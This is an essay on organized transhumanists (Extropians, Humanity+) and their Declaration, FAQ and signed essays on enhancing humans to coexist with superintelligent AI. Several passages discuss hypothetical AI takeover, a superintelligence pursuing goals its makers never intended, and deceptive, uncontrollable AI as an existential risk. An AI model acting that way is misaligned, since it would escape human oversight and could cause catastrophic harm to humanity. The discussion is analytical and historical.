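# Organized transhumanists on enhancing humans to live alongside superintelligent AI

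## Who the organized transhumanists are and what their Declaration says

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome limits such as aging and weak cognition. A few small organizations have promoted it since the 1990s, first the Extropy Institute in California and then the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now called Humanity+. Many of their writers expected humans to share the world one day with a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They also wanted people to be free to enhance themselves. The question is whether enhancement could keep humans safe in such a world, keep them relevant, or even make them the machine's equals.

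Much depends on whether enhancement comes before, alongside or after superintelligent AI. Under "enhancement first", people raise their own intelligence and the enhanced humans then build superintelligence. This works only if intelligence augmentation (raising human intelligence by drugs, genetics, implants, brain-computer interfaces or external tools) advances faster than AI research. Under "enhancement alongside AI", humans integrate with AI systems as the systems become more capable, which prevents a large gap in ability. Under "enhancement after AI", advanced AI supplies the enhancements. Humans would still be unenhanced when superintelligence arrived, so their safety would depend on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions.

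Transhumanists use "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities far exceed those of present humans. In version 2.1 of the WTA's FAQ, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the word for enhanced humans, uploads and wholly artificial minds. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom set out the steps: scan a particular brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. He added that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this.

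### From the Extropy Institute to Humanity+

Max More (formerly Max O'Connor), a British philosophy graduate who had moved to California, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), by the sociologist James Hughes, an email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and the institute's first conference in 1994. The founders used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. "Extropian" came to refer to the early, largely libertarian transhumanists around More and the institute.

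The Extropians were thinking about AI from the start. More's 1990 definition of transhumanism, which Hughes quotes, includes "artificial ultraintelligence" among the developments that would radically alter human life. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the 1994 conference, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Hughes reports that people on the Extropians' mailing list generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. In his account, an Extropian's best chance of surviving the Singularity, the rupture they expected new technologies to cause, was to keep up with technology and become posthuman. This is an early version of the idea that enhancement protects people from what AI brings. However, the wording is Hughes's, and he was a critic who disliked Extropian politics and had become secretary of the WTA shortly before he revised the paper.

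Bostrom thought the mailing list probably mattered more than the conferences. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, was one of its regulars in the mid-1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked on how to build AI that is safe for humans, also came from the list.

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced the WTA on 2 February 1998 in a mailing-list post, *Announcement* (1998). The association would try to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and tell the public about "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved. His co-founder was David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to use technology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. Hughes puts the founding in 1997, but Bostrom's post, written at the time, gives 1998.

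Bostrom later said the founders wanted an association open to transhumanists of all political views, with less of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. They kept ties with the Extropians. More and Sandberg helped write the WTA's founding documents, and by 2002, after what Hughes calls a tense start, the Extropy Institute had formally affiliated with the WTA. The WTA had about 1,500 basic members that year and about 3,000 in 2005. It changed its name to Humanity+ in 2009, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration*.

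Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More, has led both organizations. She was president of the Extropy Institute in 2005. Her curriculum vitae, *Natasha Vita More*, lists her as chair of Humanity+ from 2011 to 2018 and executive director from 2018. She held that post until August 2024, according to Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*. A notice on the Humanity+ website from later that year lists José Cordeiro as vice chair.

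### How the Declaration came about

The Transhumanist Declaration is the closest thing these organizations have to a common program, and its first version was drafted on the mailing lists within a few weeks. On 27 March 1998 Bostrom posted seven articles under the title *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998). The last article committed transhumanists to "scientific humanism" and described transhumanism as politically neutral.

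Morrow objected that the claim of neutrality was false, because anyone who accepted the other articles ought to condemn a political movement that banned scientific research. He also thought the text was more a statement of policy than of principle. In his reply of 30 March 1998, Bostrom narrowed the neutrality to parties, politicians and platforms, and proposed the name "Transhumanist Declaration". In the same message he added to the Declaration a commitment that Morrow had not asked for, to the well-being of all sentience, including sentience in "artificial intellects".

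On 8 April 1998, in a post titled *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom announced that the text was online and linked to it without quoting it. The best guide to its wording is the copy that Hughes printed in March 2002, which closely follows the March 1998 drafts. Hughes dates the first published drafts to 1999, but Bostrom's post shows that this is a year late. The Declaration was lightly revised in 2002, and Bostrom printed that version with the 2005 journal text of his history. It replaces extraterrestrials with "posthumans" and extends the right to enhancement to cover reproductive capacities.

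Humanity+ still credits *The Transhumanist Declaration* to Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), 22 authors in all, but the March 2009 version its board adopted has eight articles and keeps few of the original sentences.

| Subject | 1998 text | 2009 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human condition | Art. 1: technology will radically change humanity; redesign could reach ageing, "limitations on human and artificial intellects", unchosen psychology, suffering and confinement to Earth | Arts. 1 and 2: people could overcome aging, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth; human potential is "still mostly unrealized" |
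| Research | Art. 2: systematic research into coming developments and their long-term consequences | Art. 4: research, and deliberation on how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications" |
| Bans | Art. 3: openness to new technology gives better odds than trying to "ban or prohibit it" | No counterpart |
| Enhancement | Art. 4: a "moral right" to extend one's mental and physical capacities | Art. 8: "wide personal choice", with a list of techniques |
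| Benefits and dangers | Art. 5: it would be tragic to lose the benefits to technophobia and needless prohibitions, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct | Art. 3: serious risks, some drastic and some subtle. Art. 5: reducing existential risks is an urgent priority |
| Public debate | Art. 6: forums for rational debate, and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions | Art. 4: nearly the same |
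| Moral concern | Art. 7: all sentience, including artificial intellects and possible extraterrestrials | Art. 7: all sentience, including "any future artificial intellects" and modified life forms |
| Politics | Art. 7: modern secular humanism; no party or platform | Art. 6: policy should respect individual rights, show solidarity with all people and consider future generations |

### What changed on bans, risk and artificial minds

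The 2009 Declaration drops the 1998 version's case against prohibition, which filled article 3 and returned in article 5 with a warning about "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". The 2009 text does not argue for or against bans. Article 4 still calls for ways to speed up beneficial applications, so the change is not a turn toward prohibition. But it lets more people sign. Someone who wants to halt a dangerous line of AI research could accept all eight articles of the 2009 version, but would have had trouble with article 3 of the 1998 one. Max More continued to argue against restriction in his proactionary principle.

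Risk, by contrast, became more prominent between the 1998 and 2009 versions of the Declaration. The 1998 version gave extinction one sentence, as a counterweight to its sentence about prohibitions, and mentioned only extinction caused by "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". Hughes considers even this a departure from Extropian texts that left catastrophe out. The 2009 version devotes Article 3 to risk and allows for scenarios in which humanity loses "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". This is broader than extinction, since people could survive and still lose nearly everything they care about. Article 5 lists reducing existential risks first among the "urgent priorities" that ought to be "heavily funded".

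The 1998 Declaration predates the concept of "existential risk," which Bostrom introduced in 2002 for an outcome that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked dangers from superintelligence high on his list of such risks. In his 2005 history, he wrote that if people ever became able to build a superintelligent machine that could destroy the human race, going ahead without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features could count as a crime against humanity. The board adopted his term in 2009, which suggests that article 5 covers AI, although the article names no technology.

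Article 3 fits AI less well. It attributes the serious risks "especially" to "the misuse of new technologies", but an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended is a failure of alignment, which need not involve misuse by anyone. The word "especially" leaves room for such a case, but it is plainly not the central one.

The 2009 text has less about artificial minds than the 1998 version, which proposed overcoming the limitations of "human and artificial intellects" alike, as if the two were parts of one project. In 2009, article 1 covers only human shortcomings, and artificial intellects appear only in article 7, among the beings whose well-being Humanity+ advocates. The text does not present them as a danger, a rival or a source of help, and article 7 has no rule for cases where their well-being conflicts with that of humans.

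Article 8 of the Declaration covers enhancement. It lists aids to memory, concentration and mental energy, life extension, reproductive technology and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later), followed by "many other possible" techniques. Brain-computer interfaces and uploading would fall under that last phrase, but the article doesn't name them. It justifies all of this on the basis of personal choice, so a person who declines every enhancement is also within article 8.

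The 2009 Declaration never uses the word "superintelligence" and contains no claim that humans must enhance themselves to keep up with AI. Article 5 comes closest, listing "the improvement of human foresight and wisdom" alongside the reduction of existential risks. The Declaration doesn't connect the two, though a reader could argue from them that enhancement should come first because wiser people would handle dangerous technology better. Foresight can also improve without implants, through education or better institutions.

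The Declaration probably leaves this out because it was meant to be acceptable to all transhumanists. Bostrom described the original as a concise consensus statement, and he reported in the same history that transhumanists disagreed about the Singularity, with some thinking that AI would never bring sudden change. He also insisted that transhumanism did not depend on superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology or uploading being feasible. A text that told people to enhance themselves because superintelligence was coming would have lost some signatories.

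### Attempts to go further since 2009

In early 2013 the website Transhumanity.net called for an upgrade of the Declaration. The futurist David Wood sent in a draft, which he published as *Responding to the call for a new Humanity+ manifesto* (2013). It has an urgency that the official text lacks. "The only way to survive is radical enhancement," he wrote. AI was only a small part of his reason. The perils he listed included environmental catastrophe, new pathogens, financial collapse, mass surveillance and "moronically intelligent robots" that frustrate what humans want. When a reader suggested putting ordinary humanity in order first, Wood answered that "humanity v1.0" had bugs deep enough to risk global collapse, so it was better to migrate soon.

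Another commenter, Tim Pendry, proposed the opposite, that AI take responsibility for the complexity of modern society so that humans can stay as they are, irrational beliefs included. He also warned that some people would become something no longer human while others would not, and that the two groups might go to war. Neither man spoke for Humanity+, but the exchange shows how widely people in and around the movement could disagree about whether AI makes enhancement necessary or unnecessary.

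The call does not seem to have changed the official text. Humanity+ still publishes the eight articles of March 2009. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which has affirmed the Declaration since its founding in 2006, treats that version as current. Humanity+ does not appear to have adopted a separate statement on AI.

Its website carries Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983), which she last revised in 2020. The manifesto is easy to mistake for an official position, but only she signed it. She calls augmentation of the human body and brain "essential to prevail", whereas article 8 of the Declaration leaves enhancement to personal choice.

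## The Transhumanist FAQ on living alongside superintelligence

The Declaration never mentions superintelligence, but the WTA also published *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), a longer text that discusses it in some detail. The FAQ answers 36 questions over 56 pages, from what cryonics is to whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who had not enhanced themselves.

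The FAQ is more of a collective statement than a signed essay, but less of one than the Declaration. Bostrom wrote version 2.1 and took responsibility for any remaining errors, and he set out his later views in essays under his own name. But close to a hundred people had contributed to the FAQ in some way, including More, Vita-More, Sandberg, Hughes and Yudkowsky, and he meant it as a "broadly based consensus articulation" of responsible transhumanism. According to Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, the WTA adopted the FAQ in 2001, which must have been an earlier version. Bostrom often reported what "many transhumanists" think without citing a survey.

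Humanity+ now publishes an undated version 3.0, which repeats the 2003 passages on AI risk almost word for word. The revisers did make other changes, such as naming Max More as the originator of transhumanism. When Bostrom announced the first version in February 1999, Vita-More complained that it failed to credit More with defining transhumanism. Bostrom replied that Julian Huxley had coined the term in 1957 and that no one person had originated the concept.

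### The drafts of 1998 and 1999

Work on the FAQ began on 11 July 1998, when Bostrom (1998) posted 28 questions to a mailing list in *Let's work on the FAQ!* and asked for answers of about two paragraphs, plus witty one-liners for use in debates. One question was "How will superintelligent machines treat us humans?" Two weeks later he had changed it to ask how posthumans or superintelligent machines would treat humans "who aren't augmented", which grouped enhanced people with the machines.

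In the answer he drafted on 25 July, Bostrom (1998) hoped for tolerance and respect. He saw no obvious reason why the two groups could not live together happily, as humans do with cats and dogs, though he admitted that farm animals made "a much less appealing analogy". He added that posthumans could settle other planets. He also argued that because humans would build the superintelligences, they could influence the values of these "mind children" and should make tolerance central to them.

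Even the example of pets is not very reassuring, because pets depend entirely on their owners' goodwill. In a draft posted the same day, another contributor, Kathryn Aegis (1998), wrote that any picture of posthuman society would draw on human experiences and desires, which might have no relevance to a posthuman.

In February 1999 the list debated whether humans should build values into such minds. List member Billy Brown called it mind control. Bostrom answered that responsible parents shape their children's values all the time, and that a child with posthuman powers and no such shaping would be like a toddler with nuclear weapons. He thought it would violate nobody's rights, because the designers would be choosing which person to create, not altering an existing one. He also expected the values to last, since a being that holds a fundamental value does not want to lose it.

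Brown thought this unreliable because the more complex a mind becomes, the harder it is to predict how its moral principles will turn into actions, and because an intelligent being will tend to revise those principles over time. Yudkowsky also doubted that goals designers imposed arbitrarily would survive into the superhuman stage.

A participant who posted as den Otter proposed a different safeguard: enhancing humans first, explicitly as protection against AI. He wrote that the first superintelligences should be "*us*". He thought creating separate ones from AI was a big mistake, because a machine could understand human moral codes thoroughly and still not respect them, and that people should work on uploading instead. The 2003 answer doesn't include this proposal. Bostrom kept to the approach he had defended on the list, which was to give the machine good values.

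### How a person might become superintelligent

Bostrom defined superintelligence by what a mind can do, whatever it runs on. In his *FAQ* draft of 4 August 1998, he wrote that it could be a classical AI, a neural network or "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry". A person could therefore become a superintelligence, and he wrote that transhumanists "tend to want to" do so. In 2003 he toned this down to "many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves" and called it a long-term and uncertain goal.

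The FAQ describes two routes. One is gradual augmentation of the biological brain with nootropics (drugs that improve thinking), mental techniques, wearable computers, software agents, brain-computer interfaces and implants. Greg Burch, who drafted an answer on becoming posthuman in August 1998, thought the most likely path was gradual, with people adopting more and more powerful tools and building them into their bodies. This comes close to enhancement alongside AI, because some of the tools are AI systems. It would prevent a large gap between people and machines only if the augmented brain could absorb improvements about as fast as the machines did.

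The other route is to upload a mind and then enhance the upload, which Bostrom expected to be easier than enhancing an organic brain. He also listed uploading as one way to build a superintelligence, alongside copying the brain's learning rules and using genetic algorithms with methods from classical AI. A superintelligence that began as an upload might be "a radically upgraded version of one particular human mind".

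Whether either route would make someone the equal of an advanced AI depends on the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. A weak superintelligence is a human intellect running faster. An upload running 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain, for example, would experience about 2.7 years in one calendar day. A strong superintelligence is also better in kind. Bostrom wrote that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and that there may be kinds of intelligence that human brains could not reach at any speed.

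So a person who uploads and speeds up might keep pace with a fast machine but still fail to follow a qualitatively better one. Bostrom thought that larger or better connected neural networks might supply some of the missing abilities, but that others might require "wholesale reorganization of our cognitive architecture". He described a widely accepted view of personal identity, on which people survive uploading if their memories, values and dispositions carry over and their earlier states help cause the later ones. A reorganization thorough enough to match a strong superintelligence might not preserve all of these, so the person might not survive it.

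However, he doubted that the distinction was sharp, because a long-lived human who made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a computer can. This method would be too slow for someone who had to answer a superintelligence the same day.

### What protects people who stay unenhanced

Bostrom looked to laws and institutions to protect ordinary people from enhanced ones. He argued that these already stop groups of citizens from attacking each other, even though citizens differ widely in strength and intellect. He also doubted that humanity would split into two hostile species. He thought it more likely that there would be a continuum of people with different modifications, which would overlap with the range of unmodified people.

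His main example is that the tallest 90 percent of the population could join together to kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, but they don't. He concluded that a well-organized society can hold together even when it contains many possible coalitions strong enough to exterminate everyone else.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that a capable majority will attack just because it can. Tall people have no common cause against short ones, and they would have to organize a huge conspiracy whose members the police could still arrest one by one. The analogy fails for a single being that could defeat all the world's police and armies, because it would need no conspiracy. The analogy is also weaker for uploads than for other enhanced people. Bostrom noted elsewhere in the FAQ that uploads could multiply very quickly by copying themselves, and a million copies of one mind would presumably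 agree much more easily than a million tall strangers.

Bostrom treated the risk of a takeover differently from the height example. If a being could seize the planet, alone or in a small group, he held that its creators would have to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He also held that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and that before launching it, its builders should have to give strong reasons for thinking that doing so was less dangerous than their other options.

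The 1998 draft had nothing like this prior safety case, but the FAQ leaves open who would judge it. The standard is also relative, so a builder who believed that a reckless rival was about to launch something worse could meet it with a fairly dangerous machine. It is also unclear whom the machine should be friendly to. Bostrom counted it as an existential risk if the first superintelligence served only its programmers or the company that commissioned it, because most people would then never enjoy the benefits of posthumanity.

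Bostrom did not advise people to enhance themselves to protect themselves from enhanced humans or machines. That fits his statement that transhumanists want a world in which people can choose to stay unenhanced and have others respect the choice, since the choice would mean little if only the enhanced were safe. He described peaceful life among beings with "vastly different orders of capabilities" as a challenge still to be met, and member surveys later included a question on coexistence.

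Enhancement could even be the source of the danger. The takeover case covers someone who means to build a superintelligence or "turn themselves into" one. A programmer can try to give a machine a clear goal structure, but a person who becomes superintelligent starts with whatever motives they already had. Den Otter's proposal has the same weakness for anyone who is not among the first to upload.

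### Which technologies should come first

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that scientists should stop research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because some applications would be too dangerous. Bostrom repeated others' replies to Joy that a worldwide ban was unrealistic, that the benefits were too large to give up, and that a ban might increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and weakening those who obeyed it relative to those who did not.

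His alternative was differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. People would hold back harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. Vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defenses against self-copying nanomachines should come before many powers could build such machines as weapons.

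Bostrom expected AI to pose a serious risk only when its capabilities approached or surpassed those of humans. "At that point" one should promote friendly AI and prevent unfriendly or unreliable systems. He wanted people from many fields to think about superintelligence well in advance, but this still leaves the practical work until late, when there may not be enough time to finish it. He also wrote that "today's AI systems or their near-term successors" posed no threat to human existence, referring to the AI of 2003. Humanity+ repeats the sentence unchanged in version 3.0, where "today" now refers to far more capable systems.

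He nevertheless considered superintelligence "especially worth promoting", because it could help with many other threats. For example, it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and effective defenses. If people had a choice, he wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology "but not vice versa". He put intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance in the same group, because they could make people smarter or regulations easier to enforce. He saw a strong prima facie case for pursuing all of them "as vigorously as possible".

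The FAQ does not rank augmentation against superintelligence. The test Bostrom applies to nanotechnology seems to favor developing augmentation first. Smarter people might build a safer superintelligence, and his list of the gravest existential risks includes badly designed superintelligence but not augmentation. A friendly superintelligence could also make augmentation safer, but that is less urgent if augmentation is the smaller danger. The case for augmentation first is weaker if augmentation also speeds up careless AI research or takes too long to arrive.

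Time was a problem for genetic enhancement. Bostrom estimated that germ-line changes, which are made in eggs, sperm or early embryos and passed on to children, would need at least forty or fifty years. Scientists would have to develop and test the methods, and then a significant number of enhanced children would have to be born and grow up. Counting from 2003, that means 2043 to 2053 at the earliest.

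According to the FAQ, many transhumanists expected superintelligence before 2050, and many predicted it well within the first third of the century. Bostrom's *FAQ* draft of 14 August 1998 already included the earlier date, which he had argued for in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Genetically enhanced adults would therefore arrive at about the same time as a superintelligence built in 2050, and ten to twenty years after one built in 2033.

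The case for these dates was strongest on hardware. Bostrom's estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 10^14 instructions per second, a figure from Moravec, to 10^17. The higher estimate assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, 100 firings a second and 10 computer instructions per event. IBM expected its Blue Gene/L to reach twice the lower estimate in 2005. Bostrom admitted that it was harder to say how long the software would take.

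He concluded that germ-line enhancement would probably never have a large impact, because people would have faster methods first. He named nanomedicine, AI, uploading and somatic gene therapy, which changes the cells of a living person. But much of this list belongs under enhancement after AI, including AI itself. Nanomedicine depends on nanotechnology, which he wanted to come after superintelligence. Uploading may depend on nanotechnology too. He thought that replacing a whole brain neuron by neuron would almost certainly require it, but he also mentioned scanning the brain slice by slice with an electron microscope. In the order he preferred, the most powerful enhancements would probably come after superintelligence, and people would have drugs, software and perhaps some implants when it arrived.

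### The cost of delay against the risk of extinction

The FAQ's practical advice is mostly about staying alive long enough to become posthuman. That wasn't yet possible, so Bostrom suggested living healthily, signing up for cryonics and saving money for future treatments. He also argued for developing life extension quickly. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and each week's delay in life extension and the technologies that enable it means a million avoidable premature deaths. He told advocates of bans and moratoria to consider this carefully. Max More argued from aging again in the Humanity+ debate of January 2026.

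Bostrom applied the figure to delays in life extension and did not mention AI in that passage. But he also expected superintelligences to take over scientific research and do it better than humans, which would make superintelligence one of the technologies that enable life extension. A pause in AI development would then also mean more deaths.

However, he thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before humans could become posthuman at less than 20 percent. That figure covers nanotechnology, biological weapons, nuclear war and unknown dangers as well as AI, and he admitted that any such estimate is largely subjective.

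The FAQ doesn't compare the two numbers. A rough comparison, which is not Bostrom's, starts with the 6.3 billion or so people alive in 2003. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1 percent of them in expectation, or 63 million lives. At 150,000 deaths a day, 1.05 million people die in a week. Sixty-three million is 60 times that, so a delay of up to about 60 weeks would be worth it if it made extinction one percentage point less likely.

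The answer is proportional to the reduction in risk. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would justify six weeks, and five points would justify 300 weeks, or almost six years.

This calculation assumes that all living people count equally and that people not yet born don't count. It also assumes that a week's pause delays life extension by exactly a week, that everyone gets the treatment as soon as it exists, and that the treatment prevents every death. The last assumption is false, because the daily figure includes deaths from accidents, violence and infections that no treatment for aging would stop. If life extension could prevent two deaths in three, a week's delay would lead to 700,000 preventable deaths, and the acceptable delay would rise to 90 weeks. Slow or unequal access, which Bostrom expected, would raise it further, as would giving any weight to future generations.

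The result assumes that delay makes people safer, and it could reverse if that is wrong. A sixty-week delay might reduce the risk by far more than one percentage point if researchers used the time to learn how to give a machine friendly goals. But it could increase the risk if careful builders stopped while careless ones carried on, as the critics of Joy's proposed ban had warned. Bostrom did not estimate how much safer a delay would make people.

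He did give a rule for choosing between speed and safety. Since the benefits of technology could be so large, he wrote, getting them at all matters more than getting all of them in the best possible form, so for many practical purposes people should act to "minimize net existential risk". By that rule, a million deaths a week is a reason to hurry only if hurrying does not make a permanent catastrophe more likely.

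## Essays by Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Nick Bostrom

The FAQ's rule put avoiding a permanent catastrophe ahead of speed. Max More starts from the freedom to innovate and wants people to weigh the harms of restricting a technology as carefully as the harms of allowing it. More, Vita-More and Bostrom all go further in their signed essays than the WTA did in its collective texts, and they differ on how AI relates to enhancement.

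### More on enhancement and restriction

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More quotes the 2003 version of his Principles of Extropy. "Perpetual progress" means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness and an open-ended lifespan, and "self-transformation" includes neurological augmentation. Under "intelligent technology", he treats machines as means of improving life, not as ends in themselves. More does not justify enhancement by any outside threat, and none of these principles makes AI a rival that humans have to match.

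In "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999), Max More presented similar aims as amendments to the human constitution. People would expand their working memory and intelligence, supplement the neocortex with a "metabrain" of sensors and processors, and integrate more and more technology into themselves. These proposals are close to enhancing humans to live alongside AI, though More was motivated by self-improvement rather than fear of falling behind.

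The proactionary principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online meeting that transhumanists held in 2004 to answer *Beyond Therapy*, a critical report on enhancement by the US President's Council on Bioethics. More's premise is that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity. When someone proposes a restriction, he asks people to do the following:

1. Judge the risks and opportunities by the available science, whatever the public happens to fear.
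2. Count the costs of the restriction itself, including the benefits that people will never receive because of it.
3. Favor measures that are proportionate to the probability and size of the effects.
4. Protect the freedom to experiment and innovate.

Vita-More says the principle places the burden of proof on all sides, whereas More understands a precautionary rule to place it entirely on the innovator.

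The principle doesn't rule out a pause in AI development, because even a severe restriction could be proportionate if extinction were likely enough. In 2023 More argued that the probability was small. He took eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive. He held that all eight must be true for AI to threaten human existence, so he multiplied their probabilities. Wood (2023) set out this calculation in *The rise of AI* and objected to it.

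The result depends heavily on the inputs. To use illustrative figures that are not More's, eight conditions at 50 percent each give 0.4 percent, but at 90 percent each they give 43 percent. Each condition's probability must also be estimated assuming that the others hold. An AI that can improve itself is presumably harder to control, so treating the two conditions as independent makes the product too small.

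Wood's main objection was that AI could cause catastrophe in many ways. Someone could hack or misconfigure an AI, it could meet conditions its makers never anticipated, or it could interact badly with other AIs. He therefore wanted to add the probabilities of these routes. Addition counts a case twice if two failures happen together, but it is nearly right for small numbers. Five independent routes at 2 percent each add up to 10 percent, and the exact chance of at least one happening is 9.6 percent. More's eight conditions describe one route at best. A hacker could misuse a powerful AI that is neither unique nor deceptive, so I don't see how the product of More's probabilities could be the probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole.

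Wood also objected to More's complaint that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error. He would allow errors that cause local harm, since people learn from them, and regulate more strictly where an error could cause global ruin. This is compatible with More's third step, because whether a restriction is proportionate depends partly on the size of the possible loss.

### Why More expects a surge

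More also doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden jump. He explained why in a 1998 online colloquium on Vernor Vinge's concept of the Singularity. Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, expected superhuman intelligence to transform the world very quickly, perhaps within a month or two.

More had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, and he agreed that engineers could then speed it up. But a faster human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet worked out how to increase it. Large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

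He was even more doubtful that a superintelligence could change the world overnight, and he predicted a surge rather than a singularity. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show.

*Singularity Analysis*, a response to the colloquium, answers More by analyzing a "seed AI", a system that enhances itself. This seriously weakens his comparison with human scientists, who can't rewrite their own brains or copy their best colleagues. An AI doing research might do both, because it is a program. His point about experiments and slow institutions is less vulnerable, because better software does not make a clinical trial run faster.

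In 1998, More thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of humans and machines. He pictured even a very advanced machine working among billions of augmented humans, and he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. On this view, no large gap opens between humans and machines, because people are part of the system that is getting smarter.

More returned to the subject in two newsletter essays in 2025. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", published in June, he described factors that could slow the singularity, including companies that take years to reorganize around a new technology, rules that differ between countries, and people who distrust change. In "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in August, he asked whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding both an intelligence explosion and a point beyond which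 nobody can predict events.

One reader doubted that change was accelerating. US productivity grew by 110 percent from 1950 to 1985 but by 79 percent from 1985 to 2020, or about 2.1 percent a year against 1.7. More, who appears to have written the reply, agreed that growth had not sped up and saw no sign yet that AI was changing this. He added that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend, and that earlier figures could not rule one out.

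The surge More expects would give people longer to adapt than Vinge's scenario, but it wouldn't ensure that enhancement kept up, because the same obstacles would slow enhancement too. A company can update software overnight, while a brain implant needs surgeons, clinical trials and willing patients.

More is cautious about how soon biological advances will arrive. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts current AI designs will lead to superintelligence or solve aging in the near future. More recommends cryonics as a "Plan A" because the breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. This is closer to enhancement after AI than to adapting to it, since people in cryonic storage are waiting for a later society to revive them.

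### Vita-More on AI as part of the body

Vita-More dates the versions of her manifesto to 1983, 1998, 2008 and 2020. The statement she keeps from the first two is about self-creation. In it, she calls herself "the architect of my existence" and names longer life, greater intelligence and creativity, and space exploration as the vital issues, but does not mention AI.

In the 2020 text, Vita-More calls augmentation of the body and brain "essential for survival". She means surviving aging, not superintelligent machines, and she thinks people need augmentation until nanomedicine and other innovations resolve aging. Her "Metabrain", part of a design for a future body that she proposed in 1996, would be a prosthesis for the cortex and limbic system, engineered with AI. It would store memories, help the brain where it falters and augment intelligence. The device depends on AI good enough to build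 it, so this enhancement would come alongside advanced AI or after it.

Vita-More discusses the danger AI poses to privacy, since medicine and anti-aging databases already use it. She proposes that people legally own their bodies and minds and have a right to refuse augmentation. She does not address the harder problem of someone using the Metabrain to influence what its user wants. Whoever controlled the prosthesis could do this because the limbic system is involved in emotion and motivation. Legal ownership would be little help to a user who could not detect the interference.

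Vita-More (2026), in *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, treats AI as one of several technologies that change human capacities. She separates transhumanism from the belief in a coming Singularity. She describes uploading as "only one speculative pathway among many" and says many transhumanists focus on longer healthy biological lives in the near and medium term. She doesn't present longer life as a way to match a superintelligence. She accepts that AI at or above the human level could bring about a posthuman future, and she wants ethical governance and machine ethics to guide development.

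### Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*

The writer of the letter in Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, is the reader's own possible future self, who asks the reader to bring that future about through technology. This takes three transformations:

- **Secure life.** People must defeat the causes of early death, above all aging, and eventually move their minds "to more durable media".
- **Expand cognition.** The brain must grow beyond any human genius, in general intelligence and in special faculties such as music and humor.
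- **Elevate well-being.** People must remove the roots of suffering in the brain and make room for enjoyments that no human has yet known.

Bostrom values intelligence as both a means and an end, because people need insight to find their way and because a good life is lived in awareness. He also advises people to be cautious about redesigning their emotions until they have the wisdom to do it right, since every emotion has a function. On this view, some cognitive enhancement should come before deep changes to what people feel and want.

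Bostrom thinks the change can be as gradual as growing up, so that no one has to jump off a precipice. In "Letter from Utopia", the future self fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people, and tells them to approach the light with care and "swerve if you smell your wingtips singeing". Bostrom also shows some impatience, since his Utopians feel guilty that Utopia could have come sooner, but he gives no timetable or roadmap.

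Some of the letter's senders are AIs, described as "possible artificial persons that you might one day create". They share in the good future, and Bostrom does not present enhancement as a defense against them, although he had been warning about superintelligence for years. People can enhance themselves gradually only if nothing faster overtakes them first.

### Why Bostrom expected machines to get there first

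In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the routes to greater intelligence. He thought that biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but that machines had more room to improve and would eventually become far more intelligent.

One biological route is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose embryos with genes associated with higher intelligence. Bostrom summarizes his 2014 paper with Carl Shulman on a more powerful version. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could repeat the selection in the laboratory and cut the time per generation from decades to months. But the children would still have to grow up, as with the germ-line changes in the FAQ.

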